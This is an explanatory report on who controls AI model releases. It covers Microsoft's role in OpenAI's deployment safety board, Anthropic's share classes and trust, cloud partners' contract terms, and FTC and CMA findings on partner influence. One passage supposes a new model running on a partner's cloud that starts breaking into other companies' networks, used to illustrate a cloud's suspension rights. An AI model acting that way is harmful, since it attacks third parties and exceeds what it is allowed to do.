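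The consequences Altman faced came from OpenAI's directors, not from the DSB or Microsoft. The episode was among the complaints in Sutskever's memos, and the directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days. Toner and McCauley then lost their seats. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports McCauley's testimony that the board gave way once Microsoft worked to restore the old arrangement and employees sided with Altman. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, echoed her concerns as an expert witness and stressed OpenAI's claim to put safety ahead of profits. Musk's side was paying him and he did not witness the events, so his testimony adds little to the record of what happened.

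### Does the DSB still exist?

The joint safety board probably no longer exists in its original form, though neither company has announced its end. Shaw still spoke of "the safety board" as an existing body in June 2024. When the companies revised their partnership in October 2025 and April 2026, they announced no change to the board. The testimony about it at Musk's trial concerned 2023. A joint board could have continued without publicity, since the companies had never published much about it.

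The April 2026 terms make a strong joint board unlikely. OpenAI can now sell its products on any cloud. If the DSB still had to approve a model's first release, Microsoft would have a say in what Amazon's customers could buy, and Microsoft staff would see detailed safety documents for products that Amazon was about to sell. Amazon would have good reason to object. OpenAI had also just negotiated an end to much of its dependence on Microsoft, and is unlikely to have wanted to keep this part of it.

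Each company also has its own release procedures, which can cover most of the same review without the other's agreement. The two may still test models together, or the DSB may continue to review models that Microsoft puts into its own products. Either arrangement would help Microsoft, but neither would let it stop OpenAI from releasing a model elsewhere.

### What a joint board needs to bind both companies

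The disputes over GPT-4 suggest that Larkspur and Bexley could make a joint board harder to bypass by defining a release broadly in their agreement, so that it includes tests on the public, new features and revised versions of older models. The board itself would also have to decide any disagreement about whether something needed a review. Otherwise each company's lawyers could exempt products that company wanted to launch quickly.

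The agreement should also keep a model unreleased by default until the board has recorded its approval, and count a tie as a refusal. This gives both companies a veto, which Bexley could use to delay Larkspur's model if it sells a competing one. The companies could reduce this problem by giving the deciding vote to an outsider whom both have accepted in advance. They might also require every objection to identify a particular danger, so that Bexley could not block a release just by withholding its vote.

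Written approvals should go straight to the directors of both companies. Larkspur's chief executive could still argue for a release, but the directors would not have to rely on the chief executive to learn whether the board had approved it.

As a safeguard, Larkspur could deliver each model's weights to Bexley in encrypted form, and the board could provide the decryption key only after approval. Until then, Bexley couldn't run the kind of test that Microsoft ran in India, because it would have no working copy. The encryption would be much less useful after the first approval, since Bexley could fine-tune the decrypted model or build it into new products without returning to the board.

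Encryption can't restrain Larkspur, which made the model and already has the weights. Larkspur would have to bind itself legally, for example by promising in a stockholder agreement to release nothing without the board's consent, which Bexley could enforce by injunction. Bexley's matching promise belongs in its licence, which could begin for each model only when the board approves that model. If Bexley used a model before then, it could be sued for using Larkspur's intellectual property without a licence, which is a stronger claim than an ordinary breach of contract.

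These remedies depend on the injured company finding out in time. The DSB reportedly learned of the Indian test from accounts of the chatbot's behaviour, when the public was already using it. An agreement could require both companies to log every place where a model is running and to let the board's staff inspect the log. Even then, Larkspur would have to be willing to sue its main investor, and in the winter of 2022 OpenAI was about to accept billions of dollars from Microsoft.

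## What say do Amazon and Google have over Anthropic's releases?

Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of Anthropic, but their shares carry no vote on ordinary matters, and no published contract term lets either company block or require a model's release. Their influence comes from supplying Anthropic's computing power and, with Microsoft, bringing in nearly half of its revenue. They could slow a release or make it less profitable, but Anthropic would still decide whether to release the model.

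Most public information about these arrangements comes from the registration statement Anthropic published on 26 October 2026 and amended in November. The company's shares have traded on Nasdaq since 19 November. They opened at $111.50, above the offering price of $83, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

### Who elects Anthropic's directors?

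Anthropic has five classes of common stock, each described in NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Its board has seven seats.

| Class | Holder | Votes on general matters | Say over directors | Economic stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, 49.9% in total | Votes on three seats | Yes |
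| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are seven co-founders | 50.1%, from a single share | Normally decides those three seats | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes four directors | No |
| N | Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | None | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on a few matters | None reported | No |

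The founders' 50.1% doesn't shrink when Anthropic issues new shares. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, the weight of the Class F share adjusts for each vote. If Anthropic doubled the number of Class A shares to buy another company, the founders would still have their majority.

Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to cast the Class F votes, so any four can normally decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, therefore can't direct them alone, though Rijo found that he also votes the shares of two charities under irrevocable proxies. If the founders don't reach a majority, the Class F votes generally follow the split among Class A holders. Suppose three founders support a board candidate, three oppose her and one abstains. If Class A holders favour her by 60 to 40, the Class F votes divide the same way, and public investors have in effect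 chosen a director. Amazon and Google hold Class N, so they would have no part even in that vote.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which Anthropic set up in 2023, has places for five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trustees choose the majority of the board, but according to Libnanews they don't run the company day to day or set its strategy. If Anthropic's managers planned to launch a model that the trustees considered dangerous, the trustees could advise against it. If the four directors they had elected wouldn't act, the trustees could replace them, and the new directors could outvote the other three and order the managers to stop. But the new directors would owe their duties to Anthropic and its stockholders, not to the trust, so they might review the test results and allow the launch. Replacing directors may also take longer than launching a model.

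The trust was slow to gain its board majority. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who has followed the trust closely, says this happened on 14 April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. Narasimhan now sits on the board's safety and risk committee.

The founders can also lose their majority. If Founder LLC includes fewer than three founders for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F and Class E shares without payment. Class A holders would then decide general matters and elect the directors the trust doesn't, but the partners would still have no general voting rights. According to KSL, the board would then also divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which makes a quick takeover harder.

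### What the partners own

Asianet Newsable reports that Amazon holds 33.9% of Class N stock and Google holds 31.6%. Amazon's holding equals 14.7% of all Anthropic stock, so Class N must make up about 43% of the company. Strategic partners have therefore bought a large economic stake that carries no general voting rights.

The exception for votes that the law requires is narrow and doesn't extend to Anthropic's products. Delaware law gives a class of stock a vote on charter amendments that would harm its own rights, even if the class has no other votes. Amazon and Google together hold almost two-thirds of Class N, so they could block an amendment that, for example, stopped their shares from converting into Class A when sold.

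That conversion right lets Amazon sell votes that it can't use itself. If Amazon sold its whole stake to unaffiliated pension funds, the shares would generally become Class A and the funds could vote them. The funds would share 49.9% of the general vote with the other Class A holders, and Founder LLC would still have the rest.

Amazon's 14.7% stake appears to exceed its 12% ceiling, probably because the two percentages use different share counts. At the offering price, The Tech Portal valued Anthropic at about $1.1 trillion based on shares already issued and about $1.5 trillion on a fully diluted basis, which includes shares that options and similar rights could create. Amazon's stake is roughly 11% on a fully diluted basis, just under the ceiling.

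The ceiling gives Anthropic little protection, because Amazon can waive it. According to the filing, Amazon "has elected not to waive" it so far. Amazon also holds convertible notes, loans it can exchange for shares, and converting them all would raise its stake to 23.8%. Google can also waive its 14.99% ceiling, according to Hindustan Times. An investor that can waive its own limit probably wants the limit for its own reasons, such as avoiding the duties and regulatory attention that can come with a larger stake.

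Press reports put Amazon's investment in Anthropic at either $13 billion or $18 billion. Amazon's own quarterly report lists $18 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026), and that is the better figure for autumn 2026.

Google made its largest deal with Anthropic in April 2026, promising $10 billion immediately and up to $30 billion more if Anthropic met certain milestones (DT Next, *Google commits to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic*).

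### Contract terms that touch a release

Amazon has had some form of early access since its first deal with Anthropic in September 2023. That deal was to give Amazon and its customers preferred access to Anthropic's technology, and Anthropic promised to run its models mainly on Amazon's cloud, according to Salzburger Nachrichten's *Amazon pumpt Milliarden in KI-Entwickler Anthropic*.

Amazon said in November 2024 that when a new Claude model came out, only its cloud customers would be able to fine-tune it on their own data "for a period of time". A bank using Amazon's cloud, for instance, could adapt a new model to its own records before a competitor on Google's cloud could.

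This head start begins only once there is a model to fine-tune, so if Anthropic delayed the model by four months, the bank would wait four months too. The effect is less clear for a model that Anthropic considers safe to release but unsafe to fine-tune because customers might train away its refusals. In its announcement, Amazon describes the benefit as applying "for each model", which could mean that Anthropic must open every new model to fine-tuning. More likely, it means only that Amazon's customers go first whenever Anthropic offers fine-tuning. A company announcement is weak evidence for either reading, and the term may have lapsed since 2024.

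Amazon has no exclusive right to host Claude. In a May 2026 statement published by the Singaporean investor GIC (2026), Anthropic said Claude was available on all three of the largest clouds. Anthropic also called Amazon its "primary cloud provider and training partner", although its minimum spending commitment to Google is larger than its commitment to Amazon and runs over fewer years.

If a partner had a veto over releases, it would most likely be in Anthropic's charter or an agreement with its stockholders. Anthropic filed both kinds of document. Rijo lists five charter and bylaw documents, an investors' rights agreement, a stockholders' agreement, and the agreements that govern the trust and the founders' company. No veto over releases has come to light in them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, searched the prospectus for weaknesses in Anthropic's commitment to safety.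 He would have had good reason to include a partner's veto, but it isn't among his ten main findings.

Anthropic's cloud service contracts with the three companies cover computing power and the sale of Claude. Anthropic filed none of these contracts, so the public knows them only through Anthropic's summaries and the partners' announcements.

| Term | What is public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
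| Early access | Amazon's customers can fine-tune new models first (2024) | The length of the head start, and whether it still applies |
| Duty to offer models on a cloud | Amazon's 2023 announcement mentions future models | The distribution contracts, which are not among the exhibits |
| Exclusivity | Claude is on all three clouds | Any exclusive rights over particular features |
| Suspension | Nothing | Whether a cloud may cut off Anthropic's computing or sales, and on what grounds |
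| Termination | Anthropic can cancel its Amazon commitment only for a material breach by Amazon | Amazon's own right to terminate, and the terms with Google and Microsoft |
| Change of control | The share structure makes a takeover difficult | Whether a sale of Anthropic would end any contract |
| Conditions on funding | Google's depends on revenue, Amazon's on computing capacity | The targets themselves, which Anthropic blacked out |

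A right to suspend service would matter most for a release. Cloud companies' standard terms usually let them cut off a customer that breaks the law or endangers their systems. Anthropic may have negotiated a narrower right, but suppose Amazon kept one like this and a new Claude model running on its machines began breaking into other companies' networks. Amazon could switch off those machines even if Anthropic didn't agree that the model was dangerous, but it couldn't switch off the copies on Google's cloud.

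The exhibits include one detailed example of a supplier charging more in the event of a breach. Broadcom, a chip company, accepts up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash as rent for its equipment. The notes normally carry 9% interest, but they carry 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period". If Anthropic issued all $42 billion at the higher rate, it would owe almost $1.7 billion more in interest in the first year. A cloud contract could similarly make a release expensive without giving the partner a veto, which would discourage the release, but none of the published terms does this.

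### How the partners' money depends on releases

Anthropic's financing agreement with Google contains a weaker constraint of this kind. Part of Google's funding for Anthropic depends on revenue targets, so a long delay could cost Anthropic money. Suppose a target requires $30 billion of revenue in six months, and Anthropic is on course for $31 billion with a new model and $28 billion without it. If the board holds the model back for safety reasons, Google may keep the instalment tied to that target, even if it doesn't object to the delay or know the reason for it.

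The threat is small for now because Anthropic has far more cash than Google has left to provide. Google had $20 billion left to provide in October, then bought $10 billion of shares at the offering, which left about $10 billion. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the offering and private placement then raised roughly another $105 billion.

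Sources disagree about whether Amazon's remaining $15 billion depends on Anthropic's performance or Amazon's own. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic must meet milestones for computing capacity. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which draws on Amazon's quarterly report, describes a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing power and expires thirty months after Anthropic's listing. The second account is more plausible because Amazon builds the data centres. If it is right, Anthropic would not lose any of this money by holding back a model.

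### Dependence in both directions

Anthropic relied on Amazon and Google for sales before Microsoft became a partner. In 2025, 47% of its revenue, or about $2.16 billion, came through the two companies, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). In the first half of 2026, 48%, or about $7.8 billion, came through all three.

The cloud partners may also be taking a larger share of sales. A Reuters analysis in Business Standard put their fees at about 16 cents per dollar of cloud sales in 2025. If the three cloud providers received all of the $2.7 billion increase in Anthropic's fees to sales partners in the first half of 2026, they were taking about 35 cents per dollar. The actual figure is probably lower because other partners also receive some of those fees, but even a smaller increase from 16 cents would suggest that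 the cloud providers have bargaining power over price.

That doesn't give Amazon and Google the same power over release timing, because a model that one cloud refused would still be on sale at the other two. Threatening all of Anthropic's cloud sales would require three competitors to act together, which would invite an antitrust case.

Computing power is harder to replace than a sales channel. The October filing put Anthropic's minimum spending at $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reported that an amendment a week later raised Google's figure to $121.3 billion and the total to $276.2 billion. Anthropic owes the money even if it doesn't use the capacity, but it pays only as the providers deliver it.

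The minimums weaken Anthropic in a dispute because it can't threaten to take its business elsewhere. If Amazon asked it to postpone a model that competed with Amazon's own, Anthropic could refuse, but it would still owe the full $110 billion.

Fixed bills also give Anthropic a reason to release models quickly, whatever its partners want. It has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases across all its suppliers, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. That is about $5.8 billion a month, slightly more than its average monthly revenue in the third quarter. Its cash, including the offering's proceeds, would cover the payments due in those twelve months more than three times over, so it can afford to hold a model back for a few months. A delay long enough to permanently lose customers to rivals would be much more dangerous, because most of the payments are due after the first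 year.

But a partner that cut Anthropic off would lose Anthropic's payments, because Anthropic pays only for capacity it receives. If Amazon did so without a contractual reason, it would probably be in material breach, and Anthropic could then cancel the whole commitment. Amazon's stake in Anthropic would also lose value. A partner is therefore unlikely to cut Anthropic off outright to stop or force a release.

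Slow delivery is a more realistic form of pressure. In the filing, Anthropic acknowledges that its reliance on a few partners could create conflicts of interest and "adversely affect our access to compute". It also warns that the cloud providers can see its prices and commercial terms, which could influence how they allocate computing power. Suppose the imaginary partner Bexley must deliver new machines to Larkspur by December but could have them ready in September. After a quarrel over a release, Bexley delivers them in December. Larkspur's next model may be three months late as a result, but Larkspur has no claim because Bexley met the deadline.

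Anthropic has reduced this risk by spreading its purchases. Its commitments to the three clouds make up about 31% of the $895.4 billion. It also has $161.2 billion of equipment leases with Broadcom and has agreed to buy up to $120.5 billion of computing power from SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. These deals make it less dependent on Amazon or Google but increase its fixed costs.

### Can the founders overrule the trust?

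Before the offering, critics worried about the investors' power. Fortune (2026) described a paper that judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's but objected that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end it. In 2024, when most of Anthropic's recent money had come from Amazon and Google, TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* asked whether the structure could withstand pressure from companies that large.

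Under the new share classes, the critics have turned their attention to the founders. Mowshowitz concluded that the founders will largely run Anthropic through the Class F share, and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. This helps explain Class E, which gives employees votes on a narrow set of issues. The obvious use for those votes is to approve a change to the trust's powers that the founders also support. The press accounts don't include the majorities needed to do this.

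If that is how the override works, the founders and employees could use it to change the rules under which the trust elects directors, but not to reverse a single decision about a model. In Delaware, a board normally has to propose a charter amendment before stockholders can vote on it, and the trust elects most of Anthropic's board. The directors it elects could block the amendment by refusing to propose it, unless the charter provides another route, such as a right to redeem the Class T share. The threat of an override could still make trustees more cautious about a confrontation, particularly if they expected most employees to side with the founders.

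Employees have a financial interest in the outcome because many own shares that gain value when Anthropic grows. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, Microsoft and staff with valuable equity both pressed for his return. Rijo reports that Anthropic has decided that employees who join a competitor lose their Class E stock. This keeps the stock's votes away from rivals' staff, but it also takes them from people who leave for another developer because they think Anthropic has become careless.

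Anthropic justifies giving the founders so much power mainly by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. It tells investors that the arrangement may lead to decisions that hurt the share price. It also says the structure could make an unwanted merger or takeover harder, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. A voting majority that no one can buy is useful to a company that wants to be free to postpone a profitable model.

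There is also a case for letting someone correct the trust, because nobody outside it elects the trustees, and they could choose bad directors or lose interest in the mission. KSL quotes Anthropic's aim of preserving "long-term flexibility if circumstances change". But the trust is supposed to check the people who can apparently overrule it. If the founders wanted to release a model and the trustees wanted to wait, the founders would be settling a dispute they were part of.

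Mowshowitz also thinks the trustees look more like guardians of good corporate governance than of AI safety. Even if their powers were secure, trustees chosen for their general judgment might never challenge a release on technical grounds.

The new structure largely addresses TIME's concern about the partners' formal power. Before the offering, a broad group of investors could reportedly end the safeguard. Founders and employees now appear to hold that power, and Class N has no published role in using it. To remove the trust, Amazon or Google would have to persuade at least four of the seven founders and, on Mowshowitz's reading, the employees as well.

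## What did regulators conclude from the confidential contracts?

Competition authorities in the United States and the United Kingdom have read unpublished partnership contracts. Neither reported a term that lets a partner stop a model on safety grounds, but they found commercial terms that could delay a release. At least one developer effectively could not launch a new model before it was available on its partner's cloud. Microsoft also held consent rights, apparently over some of OpenAI's commercial activities, but their exact subject is still secret.

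### Why regulators make good witnesses

A competition authority can demand the contracts, the side letters, and the emails in which executives discussed them. It can then compare what the companies say with what they did.

This mattered in the inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers in the UK. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft could neither control nor materially influence its policy. In September 2024 it changed its account and described potential levers Microsoft held over five "critical inputs". The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) also contrasts the companies' early statements about Microsoft's consent rights with "numerous instances" in their internal documents. The CMA redacted the instances, but evidently they didn't fit the early statements well.

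The authorities were studying competition, not safety, so they had no particular reason to ask who approves the release of a dangerous model. They also had to protect commercial secrets, and the CMA removed passages from its decision at the companies' request, sometimes from the middle of a sentence that would have answered that question.

### What the FTC asked and found

On 25 January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google's parent company and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships, including how these affected "decisions around new product releases". In the full orders, the FTC asked about each partner's influence over the launch, development and discontinuation of products, and over who could access them.

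FTC staff collected evidence until September 2024 and published their findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* in January 2025. The table lists the rights the report describes and how each could affect a release.

| Right | What FTC staff found | Possible effect on a release |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | In at least one partnership, the cloud company's executives can advise the developer | The partner can argue for or against a launch |
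| Advance notice | At least one partner hears of important decisions beforehand | The partner has time to object |
| Board membership | One person sat on Microsoft's and OpenAI's boards at once for over three years | A director can vote on a launch that reaches the board |
| Exclusivity | Several partnerships limit what the developer may offer through other clouds | Some customers may have to wait or go without |
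| Parity | At least one partner's cloud must get new models as early as the developer's own interface | The developer may have to wait for the partner |
| Technology | Several partners get access to models, methods or code, in some cases with a right to sell them | The partner may be able to ship a model itself |
| Business information | Partners receive data such as revenue, customer numbers and model performance | The partner can make a better-informed objection |

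The report mentions no right to veto a model and no duty to release one. Staff had asked about launches directly, and they could have mentioned such a right without naming the companies, as they did with other terms. The omission is therefore fairly good evidence that they found none, but it isn't conclusive, because one partnership gave the cloud company a right to give input on a subject that staff blacked out.

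The director in the table was the investor Reid Hoffman, who left OpenAI's board in March 2023. Microsoft had not used a contractual right to put him there. According to the CMA, the 2019 and 2021 agreements let Microsoft appoint a director to OpenAI's non-profit, but Microsoft never did, and the 2023 agreements dropped the right.

The parity term comes closest to a power over releases. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March, and its partner needs six weeks to set up the model on the partner's cloud. The developer must hold the model back until the middle of April or break the contract. The partner has then delayed the release without objecting to the model.

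Parity can also lead a developer to release a model more widely than it would like. Larkspur might consider a model safe enough for its own interface, where its staff can watch for misuse, but not for Bexley's cloud. It would then have to offer the model in both places or in neither. The term in the FTC's report also barred the developer from offering substantially better models through its own interface, so Larkspur couldn't just give Bexley a much weaker version.

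One cloud company told either its own staff or the FTC (the report doesn't make clear which) that its "core ask" had been to receive models and updates at the same time as the developer's customers. A request in a negotiation is weaker evidence than a signed term, but FTC staff separately found that at least one partnership, whose name they redacted, effectively imposed this parity.

Staff anonymised or combined much of their evidence, so readers cannot work out the full set of powers that any one partner holds. "At least one partnership" could mean one, two or all three. A partner that can advise on a launch, insist on parity and sell the model itself has much more power than a partner with only one of those rights. Staff also noted that partners had used their consultation rights to different extents, but did not say which had used them most.

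### What the two Republican commissioners disputed

All five commissioners voted to let staff publish the report, but Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak objected to part of it. They accepted that the account of the partnerships' terms was useful but rejected the section on how the partnerships might affect access to computing power and talent, the cost of switching cloud providers, and the use of sensitive information.

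*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad predictions. Ferguson advised readers to skip the section that made them or read it "with tremendous skepticism". He wanted the FTC to avoid regulating AI hastily, but also to keep large technology companies from controlling AI developers to blunt competition from them. His objection hardly affects the question of releases, because he welcomed the part of the study that contains the findings on consultation, exclusivity and parity.

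Holyoak joined his statement. In her own, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (Holyoak, 2025), she also suggested that the FTC might later examine whether contracts between these companies include design requirements that change consumer products and restrict free speech. She did not find that any contract did so, but the possibility is relevant because a partner that can't stop a release might still have a say in what the released model refuses to do.

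The report's effect on policy was uncertain from the start. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) pointed out in August that the new Trump administration's emphasis on AI innovation seemed to be shifting the FTC's enforcement priorities.

### Three degrees of control in UK law

The CMA can review some deals in which the investor buys far less than a majority. UK merger law recognises three degrees of control:

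- Material influence means that the investor can materially influence the company's policy.
- De facto control means that the investor can determine that policy, even without a majority of the votes.
- A controlling interest gives the investor outright legal control.

"Policy" here means how the company behaves in the market, including its strategy and its ability to set and achieve commercial goals. The CMA considers votes, board seats, loans and supply contracts, and looks at how the relationship works in practice as well as at the contract terms. For AI partnerships, it asks whether the developer depends so heavily on the partner for computing, distribution or joint development that the partner can influence or control its commercial policy.

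A deal must also meet other conditions before the CMA can review it as a merger. Either the developer's UK turnover must exceed a threshold, which was £70 million in the Anthropic cases, or the two companies together must supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK. A four-month time limit also applies to completed deals.

In its explanation, the CMA gives using contractual rights to veto proposed policies as an example of exerting material influence. So if Bexley could block Larkspur's models but could not make Larkspur adopt a plan of Bexley's, it might have only material influence, the lowest degree of control. A regulator could therefore find that a partner does not control a developer even if the partner holds a veto.

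### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI by the time of the CMA's decision on 5 March 2025, but it didn't yet own ordinary shares. OpenAI's for-profit company capped investors' returns at a multiple of their investment, and its members could vote only on matters that typically protect a financial investor.

Microsoft accepted during the inquiry that it had been able to influence OpenAI's policy materially since 2019. Too much time had passed for the CMA to review how Microsoft gained that influence, so it examined whether Microsoft had since gained de facto control. The inquiry began soon after OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman and then took him back with Microsoft's support. The CMA judged that Microsoft had influenced his return but had not driven events.

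The contract favoured OpenAI on decisions about models. The CMA found that OpenAI "decides which models to develop and what research to pursue", and that it had developed models independently. Microsoft added that OpenAI launched products on its own, including ChatGPT Enterprise in August 2023, which competed for Microsoft's business customers. Microsoft wanted to show that it lacked control, so its account needs some caution, but the launch was public. If Microsoft could have vetoed OpenAI's products, it would have had an obvious motive to veto ChatGPT Enterprise.

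Microsoft's commercial rights were once much stronger. According to a footnote in the decision, the 2019 agreements made Microsoft "solely responsible for commercialising new AI technologies" from the partnership. OpenAI gained permission to commercialise some, or perhaps all, of them in 2021, but the CMA redacted the details. By 2023 each company could commercialise the technology independently, subject to several restrictions.

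That footnote supports Karen Hao's report that OpenAI's safety staff worried in 2019 about losing the power to prevent a deployment. If Microsoft alone was responsible for selling a technology, OpenAI would have had less say over when customers got it. But the footnote doesn't show that OpenAI had to hand over a model it considered unsafe.

The CMA found two main ways in which Microsoft could put pressure on OpenAI's commercial plans. The first was computing power, which OpenAI needed in rapidly growing amounts and for years could get only from Microsoft. The CMA found that Microsoft had used that position in a way that affected OpenAI's ability to commercialise its models and to work with companies that used other clouds, but it redacted what Microsoft had done.

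Consent rights were the second. The subject of these rights is blacked out too, but the CMA gave three examples in the same passage:

- In early 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about working with a software company that competed with one of Microsoft's products. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the other company apparently built its product on OpenAI's ordinary programmers' interface.
- In the same months, Apple approached OpenAI about putting ChatGPT features into its devices. Microsoft seems to have been content with the deal, and it went ahead.
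- In late 2024 OpenAI decided not to pursue something that the CMA did not disclose.

The first two examples concern which companies could work with OpenAI, not whether a finished model was ready for the public. The software company in the first example could still use OpenAI's models. The examples suggest that Microsoft had real power over distribution, because it could obstruct some of the routes by which a model reached users, but they are weak evidence that it had power over the model's first release.

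Another partly redacted sentence may explain why the October 2025 agreement stated that OpenAI could "now" release certain open-weight models. The CMA wrote that under the earlier terms neither company could make OpenAI's models [redacted]. The missing words could be "open source" or "publicly available". If that guess is right, OpenAI could not publish the weights of at least some of its models without Microsoft's agreement or a change to the contract.

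The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a "high level of material influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy but not control. OpenAI had recently found new investors, and in January 2025 Microsoft had let it obtain more computing power elsewhere. The CMA gave particular weight to the January changes, so the result might have been different a year earlier.

The campaign group Foxglove said the decision showed that the CMA had been "defanged", and pointed to the British government's call for regulators to help economic growth, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Britain ends probe into Microsoft's AI deal*. Foxglove has reason to worry about where the CMA drew the line between influence and control. But a regulator that wanted to dismiss the case quietly would be unlikely to have published so much evidence of Microsoft's influence.

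### Anthropic's partners and Mistral

The CMA looked at Anthropic's two partnerships when they were much smaller than they are now. Amazon had invested $4 billion. According to Tech Monitor, Anthropic had made a "non-exclusive, long-term commitment" to provide its models through Bedrock. The word "commitment" suggests Anthropic had some duty to offer models there, though not necessarily every new one.

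Amazon also had a right to be consulted and give advice on significant business issues at Anthropic. Competition Intelligence (2024) reports that the CMA thought such rights could in principle contribute to material influence. But Anthropic's UK turnover was no more than £70 million, and the two companies did not reach the 25% share of supply. The CMA therefore closed the case in September 2024 without deciding whether Amazon had material influence.

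The CMA did decide whether Google had material influence over Anthropic. Google had committed $2 billion to the company in 2023, according to Verdict. TechRepublic's *CMA Clears Alphabet-Anthropic Deal of Competition Risks* reports that Google held non-voting shares and convertible debt, supplied computing power, sold Claude through its cloud and could advise on important business decisions. In November 2024 the CMA concluded that these ties did not amount to material influence. The deal would also have failed the turnover test.

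In the fourth case, the CMA accepted that Microsoft had no material influence over Mistral, a French developer, according to the law firm Weil. The decision matters mainly because the CMA used it to explain how a supply or distribution contract can give a partner influence over an AI developer even without a large shareholding.

### Could a partner have had a veto anyway?

The four decisions support quite different conclusions about a veto over releases.

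| Partnership | What the CMA decided | Would a broad veto be consistent with that? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | High material influence, no control | Yes, though the published evidence points against one |
| Amazon–Anthropic | No decision on influence, because the deal was too small in the UK | Yes |
| Google–Anthropic | No material influence | Very unlikely |
| Microsoft–Mistral | No material influence | Very unlikely |

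The Google decision is the most informative. The CMA found that Google lacked even the lowest degree of control over Anthropic. It could hardly have done so if Google had been able to block any new Claude model in November 2024, because the timing of new models is central to how an AI developer behaves in the market. A much narrower veto might not have counted as control. For instance, a right to stop only models that could help someone build a biological weapon would rarely affect Anthropic's commercial strategy.

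By contrast, the CMA closed the Amazon inquiry because of Anthropic's size in the UK, and it would have had to do so even if Amazon had held a veto over every model. The result therefore does not show that the CMA found Amazon's rights to be weak, although headlines described it as "cleared by the regulator".

Microsoft had strong influence over OpenAI, but influence over a company's commercial policy is broader and vaguer than a right to stop a particular act. OpenAI might have dropped a plan that its contract allowed because it expected Microsoft to provide less computing power in response. A partner could also hold a legal veto over one narrow matter and have little influence over anything else.

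The test also gives partners a reason not to ask for a veto. Suppose Bexley wanted the right to approve all of Larkspur's releases, purely to keep dangerous models off the market. That right could expose the investment to a merger review, because the CMA's definition depends on Bexley's ability to influence Larkspur's policy, whatever its motive. Advice and consultation are less likely to lead to a review, as the Google case shows.

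### Findings that newer contracts have overtaken

All these findings predate the agreements that Microsoft and OpenAI announced in October 2025 and April 2026. Those agreements made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft for computing power and sales, so they probably weakened the influence that the CMA described. But Microsoft now owns a stake in a conventional company, and the CMA could not assess the rights that come with that stake because the restructuring had not yet happened.

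The parity term that FTC staff found may have lapsed or may survive in another form. OpenAI's current promise to launch products first on Azure is similar but in one respect stricter, because parity requires only that the partner not be last.

Anthropic's arrangements have changed even more. Its partners have invested many times what the CMA considered, though their shares still carry no general votes. Anthropic's UK sales would probably no longer be too small for the CMA to have jurisdiction over Amazon's partnership. Its revenue was about $16 billion in the first half of 2026, and at that rate UK sales would exceed £70 million even if they made up well under 1% of the annual total. The CMA can't reopen an old investment just because the developer has grown, so it would still need a recent change in Amazon's degree of control.

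Neither the October nor the April announcement mentions the consent rights that the CMA found in Microsoft's earlier agreement. These rights may have ended with Microsoft's exclusive licence, or OpenAI may still need Microsoft's consent for some of the ways it sells its models.

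## How much can a partner achieve by pressure alone?

In November 2023 Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board, but it helped to reverse the board's dismissal of Sam Altman within five days by offering jobs to him and his staff. Since then, investors have attached conditions to their money and Microsoft has reportedly considered a lawsuit. This pressure has affected OpenAI's legal structure and where it sells its products. No public evidence shows that such pressure made OpenAI release a finished model or hold one back. The closest case is a 2022 revenue target, which gave OpenAI a reason to bring products to market quickly.

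Much of this evidence comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, which he lost on 18 May 2026. The jury found that he had missed a three-year deadline for suing, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, and the judge accepted its advisory verdict. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) reports that the claim that Microsoft had aided a breach of charitable trust failed on the same ground. The court therefore didn't decide whether Microsoft's influence over OpenAI was improper. Musk said he would appeal, and a week later Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*, wrote that Musk's lawyers were also preparing for a possible second phase on competition law.

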